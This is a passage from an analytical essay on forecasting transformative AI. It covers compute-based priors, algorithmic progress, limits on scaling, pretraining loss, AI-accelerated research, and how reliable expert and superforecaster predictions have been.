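The rows for effective compute are the better guide, because the rows for physical compute assume that better algorithms don't reduce the compute AGI needs, which hardly anyone believes. Davidson's long-tailed beta-geometric prior, with the same starting point and median as the second row, gives 3.5%, compared with 6.3% for that row.

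The rate of algorithmic progress is the least certain input. *Algorithmic progress in language models* used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months. Halving every 8 months is 2.8-fold progress a year, close to Crox's figure, but the interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. With physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year, the probability for 2027 could be from 4.4% to 14%.

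Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, got a lower rate by training small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, they come to a factor of 44 in six years, or 1.9 a year, which would put the chance for 2027 at about 5%. They used at most 10^19 FLOP per model and tested mostly on easy multiple-choice questions, so frontier developers may have gained more.

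### An even prior and an uneven forecast

Because g varies over time, a forecaster who gives every order of magnitude the same probability will give some years a higher probability than others. Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explained this in 2023 in Patel's interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He cited an Epoch AI history of training runs that covers perhaps 24 orders of magnitude since 1952. A little more than half of that growth came before 2010, so developers crossed roughly 0.2 orders a year before then and 0.9 a year afterward, about four times as fast. Someone who gave each order a 5% chance would have put the yearly chance at about 1% in the first period and above 4% in the second, even if they had learned nothing about AI except how fast training compute was growing.

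Shulman's rough lower limit was the computation a fruit fly's brain does in one minute, which he thought was too little for anyone to build AGI. Calculators do beat people with a tiny fraction of a brain's computation, but only on a task that suits the speed and reliability of computers. His rough upper limit was a brute-force search like evolution's, minus the orders of magnitude that engineers could save with simple shortcuts. He expected the current scale-up to cover about half of the remaining range in roughly ten years, so he put about half his probability on AGI arriving during it, assuming anyone ever builds AGI.

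The 50% chance within ten years depends on developers crossing half of the 16 orders of magnitude between GPT-4's 10^25 FLOP and evolution's 10^41, which takes 0.8 orders a year. Reserving 20% for requirements above the range, as Davidson does, lowers the chance to 38%. Developers have roughly kept to that pace since GPT-4. If the forum estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a 2026 model is right, physical compute has grown by about 0.6 orders a year, which is below 0.8, but counting better algorithms raises the pace to about 1.1.

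Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Shulman, wrote in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that AGI would come "this decade or bust", then qualified "bust" to mean a lower probability per year after that. Training compute had been growing more than fourfold a year, and he argued that limits on chips, power and the share of world output spent on training would keep this growth from continuing beyond 2030. Progress would then have to come mostly from algorithms, where researchers would already have found the easy improvements.

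Rough arithmetic supports the date. In the 2023 interview, Patel recalled an estimate of about $50 million for training GPT-4, and Shulman said that budgets were doubling about every six months. At that pace, a single run would cost $100 billion in late 2028 and $1 trillion, or about 1% of world output, in 2030. By late 2033 it would cost as much as the world produces in a year.

The next table shows how much the forecast changes if fast growth ends. It assumes that effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 each year through 2030, which gives a 25% chance of AGI by then, and compares four scenarios for the following decade. In the last three, spending stays flat and physical compute grows only because computation gets cheaper.

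| After 2030 | Orders a year | Chance in 2031, given none before | Chance of arrival in 2031–2040, as of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth continues | 1.03 | 8.3% | 45% |
| Flat spending, algorithms improve 3 times a year | 0.60 | 4.8% | 36% |
| Flat spending, algorithms improve 1.7 times a year | 0.36 | 2.9% | 22% |
| Flat spending, no better algorithms | 0.12 | 1.0% | 7% |

In the third row, the four years to 2030 get more probability than the ten years after them. The yearly chance drops from 7.7% in 2030 to 2.9% in 2031, although the prior over compute is flat. In the first row, developers reach 10^41 FLOP in early 2038, and the remaining probability is the chance that the requirement lies above the range.

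Patel's argument is sound if both of its premises hold, but it depends heavily on the one about algorithms. In the second row, where algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the drop is moderate, and the 2030s as a whole still get more probability than the rest of the 2020s. Someone who says "this decade or bust" has to believe that algorithmic progress will slow along with spending. Patel's own predictions were less stark, though. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a human by 2032, after the scaling he described would have ended.

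### How long the fast years can last

The forecaster still has to choose the year when fast growth stops. Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades, objects to extending a trend such as Nvidia's revenue without a theory of why it should continue. His example is the dot-com boom, which looked like a steady trend until the bust.

This is a good objection to a forecast that runs the 10.7 forward indefinitely. But the conversion works for any path of compute, and Patel's version already assumes that the trend ends, so the dispute is about when it ends. If fast growth ends in 2028 instead of 2030, and the third row of the table describes the years after that, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is 17% instead of 25%. If fast growth lasts until 2033, the chance by the end of that year is 44%, compared with 32% if it ends in 2030.

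Redwood Research gives a physical reason to expect a slowdown. In May 2025, it guessed that AI chips used about 15% of the capacity of chip factories. Going from 15% to all of it takes fewer than three doublings, or 0.8 orders of magnitude, after which the industry has to build new factories to go faster. Redwood expected compute scaling to slow by around 2029, either for this reason or because investors stop increasing their spending. It expected AI progress to slow perhaps two or three years later, which would put the drop in yearly probability in the early 2030s.

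Developers have already run into shorter-term limits. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. That would have tied up nearly half of the company's chips for months, when it also needed them for experiments and serving customers. Each new GPT model had used about a hundred times the compute of the one before. Josh You thought a hundredfold increase every two years was unrealistic, since the company's capacity would have to grow tenfold a year. A hundredfold increase every three years might be feasible, but would still require almost fivefold growth a year.

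Power is another constraint, since each jump in scale needs a larger site. The forum post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* projected that the recent pace of compute scaling would last until 2026, when developers would complete the first one-gigawatt campuses for a single AI company.

So there is more reason to doubt growth after 2030 than before it. Frontier language models have recently grown fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude of physical compute, and You's remarks suggest that developers will struggle to keep that up. It is a fair reading of this evidence to take 3.6 as the central figure for the next few years and let it decline afterwards, though the exact year of the decline is a guess.

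### What should count as compute

All these figures describe the largest training run, and developers now get a lot of their progress from other uses of compute. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward the model for succeeding at tasks such as writing code.

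OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that Anthropic computes from benchmark results. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137. So OpenAI's larger pretraining run produced a weaker model than extra reinforcement learning did. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported some of these numbers in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

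Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, under a fifth of Grok 4's compute, and many with far less. The forum estimate for Mythos 5 can only be right if that model is an exception. Under Davidson's rule, only a record-breaking run counts as a new trial, so most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not affect the forecast. The largest physical run is therefore a poor input for the current period.

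There are three other candidates. The smallest change is to count all of a model's training compute, including reinforcement learning. Expanding reinforcement learning can raise the total only so far. If a developer starts with very little and expands it until it matches pretraining, total training compute doubles, which is 0.3 orders of magnitude, or about half a year of growth at 3.6 times a year. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* similarly argues that recent gains in the length of tasks AI can complete may come from reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining, and that if so, the catch-up brings the long-run trend forward by less than a year. Any further benefit has to count as algorithmic progress.

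A developer's total research compute is the fairest comparison with the top of the range, because both include failures. Evolution's 10^41 FLOP covers every animal that ever lived, including the unsuccessful ones, while a final training run leaves out the developer's failed experiments. Using research compute instead of the final run makes only a small difference. If research compute is ten times larger, the starting point moves up by one order of magnitude and the chance per order rises from 5.2% to 5.5%. The ratio between the two affects g only while it is changing, and it can't keep changing for long.

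Inference, the computation used to run a finished model, is harder to include in the forecast. Transformer cites one estimate that inference uses 44% of OpenAI's compute. A model that can think for longer, or work as thousands of copies, can do more without further training. Davidson expected that if nobody could train AGI by about 2035, developers would still have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best existing systems. He thought this alone could easily bring AGI forward by about five years, assuming his best guess that training it would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. A forecaster can allow for this by lowering the training requirement as inference capacity grows, but adding inference compute to the training total as well would count it twice.

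### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

Pretraining loss is another measure of progress. In an analysis for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cotra and Denain used OpenAI's figures and found that the yearly fall in loss increased sevenfold in February 2026, from about 0.022 to about 0.156.

Putting this number straight into the conversion would be a mistake, because the loss figures understate how many effective orders OpenAI crossed before 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining barely improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models still became much more capable, mainly through reinforcement learning. Without allowing for this, a fall of 0.022 would match the 1.03 effective orders a year that Crox measured, a fall of 0.156 would match 7.3 orders, and the flat prior would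 give AGI a 44% chance of arriving in a single year.

Some of the 2026 fall may also be delayed progress. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described the model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied its accumulated ideas and then used the compute it had built up in the meantime. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to about 0.76 for the model that began solving open mathematical problems in 2026. Over roughly three and a half years, that is a fall of 0.04 a year, twice the earlier rate.

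OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* partly agrees. It attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, but thezvi doubts this. Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base model at 0.819 on the same data, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives some reassurance that the test works across companies.

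Converting loss to compute is itself also a problem. Some text is unpredictable, so no model can reach a loss of zero, and nobody knows the lowest loss possible. As models approach that limit, smaller drops in loss will correspond to larger gains in ability. For now, the data are good evidence that g was higher in 2026 than in the years before, but weak evidence of how much higher. A forecaster who doubled g for 2027 would raise the probability of transformative AI that year from about 6% to 12%.

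### When AI speeds up AI research

So far g has come from human effort and budgets. If AI does part of the research, algorithms improve faster and developers cross more orders of magnitude each year. If AI takes over 20% of the tasks in AI research at negligible cost and the researchers move to the rest, they finish 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as fast. Davidson similarly expected a speed-up of about 1.3 times when AI does 20% of the tasks, and about 1.8 times at 40%. He thought that by the time AI could readily do a fifth of the cognitive work in the economy, effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year and might grow a hundredfold. Hundredfold growth crosses two orders of magnitude a year, which gives a 12% chance a year on the flat prior.

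METR tried to measure this effect at Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public version, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment.

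The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic may instead have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. OpenAI's scores also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody attributed that to AI agents. Anthropic's rate doubled a year later, but the frontier as a whole sped up only once. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* (2026) is consistent with the 2024 part of this account, since three of its four measures of capability sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. The explanation is plausible, though METR's redacted evidence may answer it. If nostalgebraist is right, the higher rate should hold steady, but if METR is right, it should keep rising as the models improve.

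The difference is largest after spending levels off. With flat budgets and algorithms improving threefold a year, developers cross 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale, to ninefold a year, the total would be 1.07 orders, slightly above today's rate, and Patel's drop in yearly probability would disappear. Shulman gave a reason to think software could sustain progress this way. A better chip design helps only chips made afterwards, while a better algorithm works immediately on every existing chip.

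History also suggests that more research effort brings large gains. In the data that Shulman cited, computing performance rose a millionfold while the research workforce grew 18-fold, which is almost five doublings of performance for each doubling of researchers. When AI systems do the research, a doubling of compute also roughly doubles the research workforce. But researchers need compute to test their ideas, and they would have little extra if budgets were flat. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic, but compute was growing rapidly at the time, and thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

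A forecaster who includes this effect can no longer treat available compute and the requirement as independent. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks needs a ten-thousandth of the effective compute that AGI does. If AGI needs 10^33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, such AI needs 10^29. Grok 4's training run has already passed that in effective compute, so the speed-up should have begun. If AGI needs 10^39 FLOP, the speed-up starts at 10^35, which developers would reach in about 2034 if growth is fast until 2030 and then slows to 0.36 orders of magnitude a year. Automation therefore makes developers reach the lower requirements much sooner, but has little effect on when they reach the highest ones.

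## Why expert judgement of feasibility may be unreliable

The forecasts above treat the compute requirement as almost unknown, yet many people who work on AI have firm opinions about it. Some feel that a thousandfold increase in compute would obviously be enough for transformative AI, and others feel that no increase ever would be. Anyone who keeps a wide prior after hearing these opinions needs a reason to set them aside. One such reason is this argument:

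1. Forecasters often judge by feel that some amount of compute would obviously suffice, or never would.
2. For unprecedented technology, feelings like these have little record of tracking the truth.
3. An unreliable report should barely move a prior.
4. So belief about the compute requirement should stay close to the wide prior.

There is now a fair amount of evidence on whether people's feelings about feasibility in AI are accurate. How much weight to give an unreliable judgement can be calculated, and the answer depends on the kind of unreliability.

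### What an expert's "no" is worth

Suppose an expert says that six more orders of magnitude of effective compute will not be enough for AGI. Under Davidson's even spread from 10^21 to 10^41 FLOP, updated on the failures up to late 2026, the chance that they will be enough is 36%. The odds are therefore 64 to 36 against, or 1.78 to 1. By Bayes' rule,

odds against after the verdict = odds against before it × P("no" if not enough) / P("no" if enough).

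The fraction is the likelihood ratio. If the expert would say "no" about as often in either case, the ratio is close to one and the verdict barely changes the odds.

A cautious expert might say "no" 96% of the time when the compute is not enough and 80% of the time when it is. A "no" is then 1.2 times as likely when the compute is not enough, so hearing it raises the odds against success from 1.78 to 2.13 and lowers the chance of success from 36% to 32%. A more discerning expert might say "no" 75% of the time when the compute is not enough and 15% of the time when it is. The ratio is then 5, so a "no" raises the odds against success to 8.9 and lowers the chance to 10%.

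The two experts differ much less in accuracy. If the chance of success is 36%, the cautious expert is right 69% of the time and the discerning one 79%. But someone who always says "no" is right 64% of the time and gives us no information.

The cautious expert's "yes" is stronger evidence than their "no". They say "yes" 20% of the time when the compute is enough and 4% of the time when it is not, so a "yes" is five times as likely if the compute is enough, and hearing one should raise the chance that it is from 36% to 74%. Even when we have good reason to ignore a habitual sceptic's doubts, we should still take their rare enthusiasm into account.

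Weak verdicts also add up. If ten experts each have a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and make their mistakes independently, their combined ratio is 1.2^10, or about 6, and ten "no" verdicts lower the chance to 8%. Staying near the prior requires the further claim that the experts' errors aren't independent, which is plausible for researchers who read the same papers and attend the same conferences.

The argument applies only to judgements given without reasons. Rohin Shah, for example, doubted the brain-simulation project because there was no working simulated worm. Other people can check that claim and decide what it proves, whatever they think of his intuition.

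### Flight, fission, chess and fusion

The familiar evidence that experts misjudge feasibility is a collection of embarrassing predictions. In October 1903 the astronomer Simon Newcomb suggested in a magazine essay that flight might be a problem people would never solve, and the Wright brothers flew eight weeks later. Wilbur Wright admitted in 1908 that he had told his brother in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years. Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, said in 1933 that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". In early 1939 Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10%, and in December 1942 his team in Chicago produced one.

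Experts have also been too optimistic. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference in 1955 that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. In 2006 the members of ITER, the international fusion reactor in France, planned a first plasma for 2016. ITER's 2024 schedule put the start of research operations in 2034.

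These cases suggest no simple correction to expert judgement, because the errors went in both directions. Wright and Fermi were too pessimistic about projects they then completed themselves, while Simon was too optimistic about a field he had helped to found.

Lists of failed expert predictions are weak evidence about how reliable experts are, because people collect errors and forget correct verdicts. In 1775, the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines. This judgement that an unprecedented technology was infeasible has held up for 250 years. Some of the entries in these lists are also doubtful. Writers often credit Lord Kelvin with saying that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible. That quote has no reliable source, although he did write in 1896 that he had no faith in any flight except ballooning.

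Suppose an expert judges 100 proposed technologies, ten of which turn out to be feasible. The expert wrongly dismisses three of those ten and wrongly endorses five of the other ninety. Someone collecting famous errors would find eight, some of them spectacular. But the expert said "no" to 94% of the infeasible proposals and 30% of the feasible ones, so each "no" had a likelihood ratio of about 3 in favour of infeasibility. To estimate this ratio we need the correct verdicts as well as the errors, so we need forecasts that somebody recorded in full before the outcome.

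### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known recorded forecasts come from a series of surveys that began in 2016. The largest, described by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, took place in October 2023. It had responses from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of the people contacted. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. The corresponding date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, so it moved one year earlier over six years, then thirteen years earlier in about fourteen months.

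The large shift between the two surveys may be reasonable, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in that time. But the wording of the question changed the answers even more. Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years ahead. The 50% point was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second.

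Another question asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task, better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2116, 69 years later than the answer for tasks, though an occupation seems to be made of tasks. The gap also appeared in the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), in which 352 researchers put full automation of labour 122 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs. Some respondents may also have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines.

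A "not before 2045" from one of these researchers therefore has a likelihood ratio close to one, because the same researcher would often have answered differently if the question had been worded differently. Changes in the answers over time are better evidence than the dates themselves. Even the respondents whose wording produced the later answer put the 50% point 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the whole 2022 sample.

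*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that some participants in the 2016 survey answered again in late 2019, and their 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the change was not statistically significant. Still, the date moved later even though AI had made plenty of progress in those three years, whereas the change in 2023 was to an earlier date.

### The 2022 tournament

Unlike surveys about AGI, shorter-range forecasts can already be scored. From June to October 2022, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened in AI.

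| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If we multiply each group's four probabilities, the outcomes were about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. This ratio overstates the experts' advantage, because the same cause, the rapid improvement of language models, contributed to all four results.

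The climate questions cast doubt on whether the experts had any special insight. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million. Specialists therefore expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, but were more accurate only in the field where progress was fast. An expert who always expects fast progress in their own field has a likelihood ratio of one, like the expert who always says "no".

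In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views about risks by 2100. Short-range accuracy may therefore not help us identify people with good long-range judgement.

Some of the long-range answers were inconsistent. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that the superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which world output exceeds 115% of its earlier peak. When asked directly whether such a year would occur by 2100, they gave 3%. Experts gave 16% for 2070 and 10% for 2100. An event can't be less likely to happen by 2100 than by 2070, so at least one answer in each pair wasn't carefully considered.

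### Forecasts about famous mathematical problems

Mathematics allows a direct test of judgements about feasibility, because forecasters had made predictions about problems that looked out of reach. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and mathematicians had solved only one of them before 2026. The researchers in the 2023 survey expected that AI could solve a long-standing problem of this kind without further human help by 2050, 27 years later. The 17 people who answered *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median date of December 2035.

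In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In October it proved a weaker version of another, the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude, and independent groups confirmed it by computer the next day. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, had never expected to see even the weaker version proved in his lifetime, according to *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

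Some of the forecasts were less wrong than this suggests. Alpöge steered the work on the Riemann hypothesis, while the survey and Metaculus asked about AI working alone. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) allowed for human collaborators. It asked 339 experts for the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem. The median was 60% by 2040, and about 20% by 2030.

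That 20% partly reflects the question's resolution rules. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also worked on the panel, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that the question counts only solutions the Clay Institute accepts, and that the institute's rules require at least two years to pass after publication. A solution in 2029 would therefore have been too late for the 2030 forecast. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize for the Riemann hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so the question remains formally open.

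The panel disagreed widely. A quarter of the experts gave AI more than an 81% chance by 2040, and another quarter gave it less than 30%. The optimists now look much better, but in 2025 nobody had a way to tell which quarter to trust. One insider whom forecasters could have trusted was Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said at the beginning of 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away. He was right to within about three months, although a rival company got there first. Mayland gave the remark a lot of weight and put the chance for 2030 at 40%, twice the panel's median. The remark is a success for an insider's intuition, but many executives have made bold predictions, and people remember this one because it came true.

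It is unclear how much this matters for transformative AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability to solve such problems doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. The forecasters who misjudged how soon AI would solve such problems may still be right that it will take much longer to do everything else.

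### Forecasts of spending and compute

Forecasters did better on the compute itself. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median forecasts were $35 million for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 and about 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which together imply a run of roughly 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a training run had already passed $35 million in 2023, and Grok 3 passed 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, so the implied compute forecast was at least four times too low.

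Cotra erred in the other direction. Her inputs for 2025, $1 billion and 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, imply a run of 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP, about eight times the size of Grok 4's. By 2022 she had already become more doubtful of a billion-dollar run.

Both misses are smaller than one order of magnitude, so they hardly matter next to a disagreement of seventeen orders about the requirement. The growth rates matter more, because errors in them compound. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest run to double every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050, while Cotra expected it to double every 2.5 years. Shulman estimated in 2023 that it was doubling every six months. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' numbers into Cotra's model but kept Cotra's beliefs about the requirement, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090.

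Algorithmic progress was the only input that the superforecasters expected to improve faster than Cotra did. They expected the compute needed for a fixed result in image recognition to halve every 1.6 years, while Cotra used 2 to 3.5 years for the compute that transformative AI would need. Epoch AI's estimate from past data was a halving time of about nine months.

### The panel's view of AGI in 2026

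More recently, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast AGI directly, meaning AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

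For the typical expert, multiplying 80% by 25% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. If fast growth ends in 2030 and algorithms then improve by a factor of 1.7 a year, the flat prior implies a 47% chance by 2040. Even with no algorithmic progress after 2030, it implies 32%. Someone who accepts the argument that expert intuition is unreliable would stay near 47%, while someone who trusts the expert panel and the prior equally would average them to get about a third.

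The panel's record on shorter-term questions doesn't make the choice easy. It also forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long a human expert would need. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, compared with the 1.5 hours AI had reached when the survey opened. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the increase that the forecasters expected over more than eight months had happened in less than three weeks.

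Wording is a problem here too. *A major flaw* (2025), a forum post, criticises the panel's first report for presenting estimates about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 as probabilities. Respondents had estimated what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. Someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would not be giving rapid progress a 23% chance of being the majority view.

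### When expert intuition is good

Daniel Kahneman, who documented errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the skill of firefighters and nurses, set out to find where they disagreed about intuition and published the result in 2009. They concluded that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to learn from and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. People who predict the distant future of a unique technology meet neither condition, whereas chess players meet both.

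AI researchers get feedback on only some of their judgements. They see within weeks whether a larger model scores better, and they see this many times over a career, so they may be good at predicting what the next training run will achieve. But nobody has had feedback on a guess that 10^35 FLOP would be enough for transformative AI.

Two results fit this account. Between 2021 and 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ran contests to forecast scores on AI benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both AI experts and superforecasters at first underestimated progress, with the real scores far out in the tails of their forecasts. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had learned from feedback and improved, while the superforecasters still guessed too low. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts* (2016)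 covers forecasts that people made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. So expertise can help over decades in some subjects.

Experts' near-term forecasts do contain information. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that educated members of the public scored about as well as the participant at the 3rd percentile. The median of all participants' forecasts beat a typical individual by about one standard deviation, as we would expect if people's errors partly cancel. But individual forecasters didn't beat rules that predict no change or extend the current trend, and the median forecast didn't clearly beat the trend either. For compute, where the trend is long and steady, this favours extrapolating the trend over asking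 people to forecast the next year.

The claim that intuitions about feasibility have little record of being right is well supported for the compute requirement, which is distant and unprecedented, but poorly supported for the next model. Since 2021, forecasters of AI benchmarks and mathematics have mostly underestimated progress, so there is more reason to discount their doubts than their optimism. This pattern may not last, since the founders of AI overestimated progress in the 1950s and 1960s.

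### Choosing a range is also a judgement

An ignorance prior still depends on human judgement, because someone has to choose its range. Davidson's even spread is based on the feasibility claim that evolution's 10^41 FLOP has an 80% chance of being enough, which leaves 20% of the probability above the range. An expert who says "never" might lead a forecaster to raise that 20% to, say, 50%.

On the physical reading, increasing the reserve from 20% to 50% cuts the chance that three more orders of magnitude will be enough from 16% to 9%. An expert's "no" with a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 would have the same effect. A forecaster who gives other people's verdicts a ratio of only 1.2 but picks the reserve by feel is trusting their own intuition much more than anyone else's.

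The range of an ignorance prior can rest partly on reasons that hold regardless of anyone's intuitions, such as evolution's success in producing intelligence. But choosing the range still takes judgement, because nobody knows how lucky evolution was or how much compute it would take to simulate its environment. Priors that count failed trials also depend on judgement, since Davidson's first-trial probability of 1/300 is a judgement of how hard AGI looked in 1956. Cotra, too, used judgement to weight her biological estimates against one another.

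To be consistent, a forecaster who uses expert opinion to set the upper end of the range should also give it weight afterwards. Someone who gives it no weight throughout should spread belief over several upper ends and reserves, which gives probabilities from 6% to 36% for three more orders of magnitude. The argument from unreliable intuition then supports a wide range of forecasts rather than any particular wide prior.

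### Ord's argument from disagreement

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues for a wide distribution over AI timelines without dismissing the experts. He starts from the fact that informed people have disagreed for years and still do, although nearly all of them have shortened their forecasts as evidence came in. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, while Ege Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. Ord argues that you can hold a narrow distribution only if you think your peers very rarely see things more clearly than you do, when in fact they do about half the time. These peers also come from different fields, and no one person can judge all of their evidence.

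Ord adds that the experts' own distributions are already broad. Kokotajlo, who has a reputation for short timelines, thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gives only a 27% chance of it arriving by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 years to 100 years, and he argues that this breadth is a reason to plan for several possible dates.

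In the panel's data, Murphy and colleagues found that 49% of the variation in experts' forecasts came from the uncertainty each expert expressed and 51% from differences between experts. Pooling the forecasts therefore gives roughly twice the variance of a typical expert's own forecast, so an expert who took the others seriously would need a distribution about 1.4 times as wide. These figures are averages over many questions, most of them about nearer-term events than the arrival of AGI.

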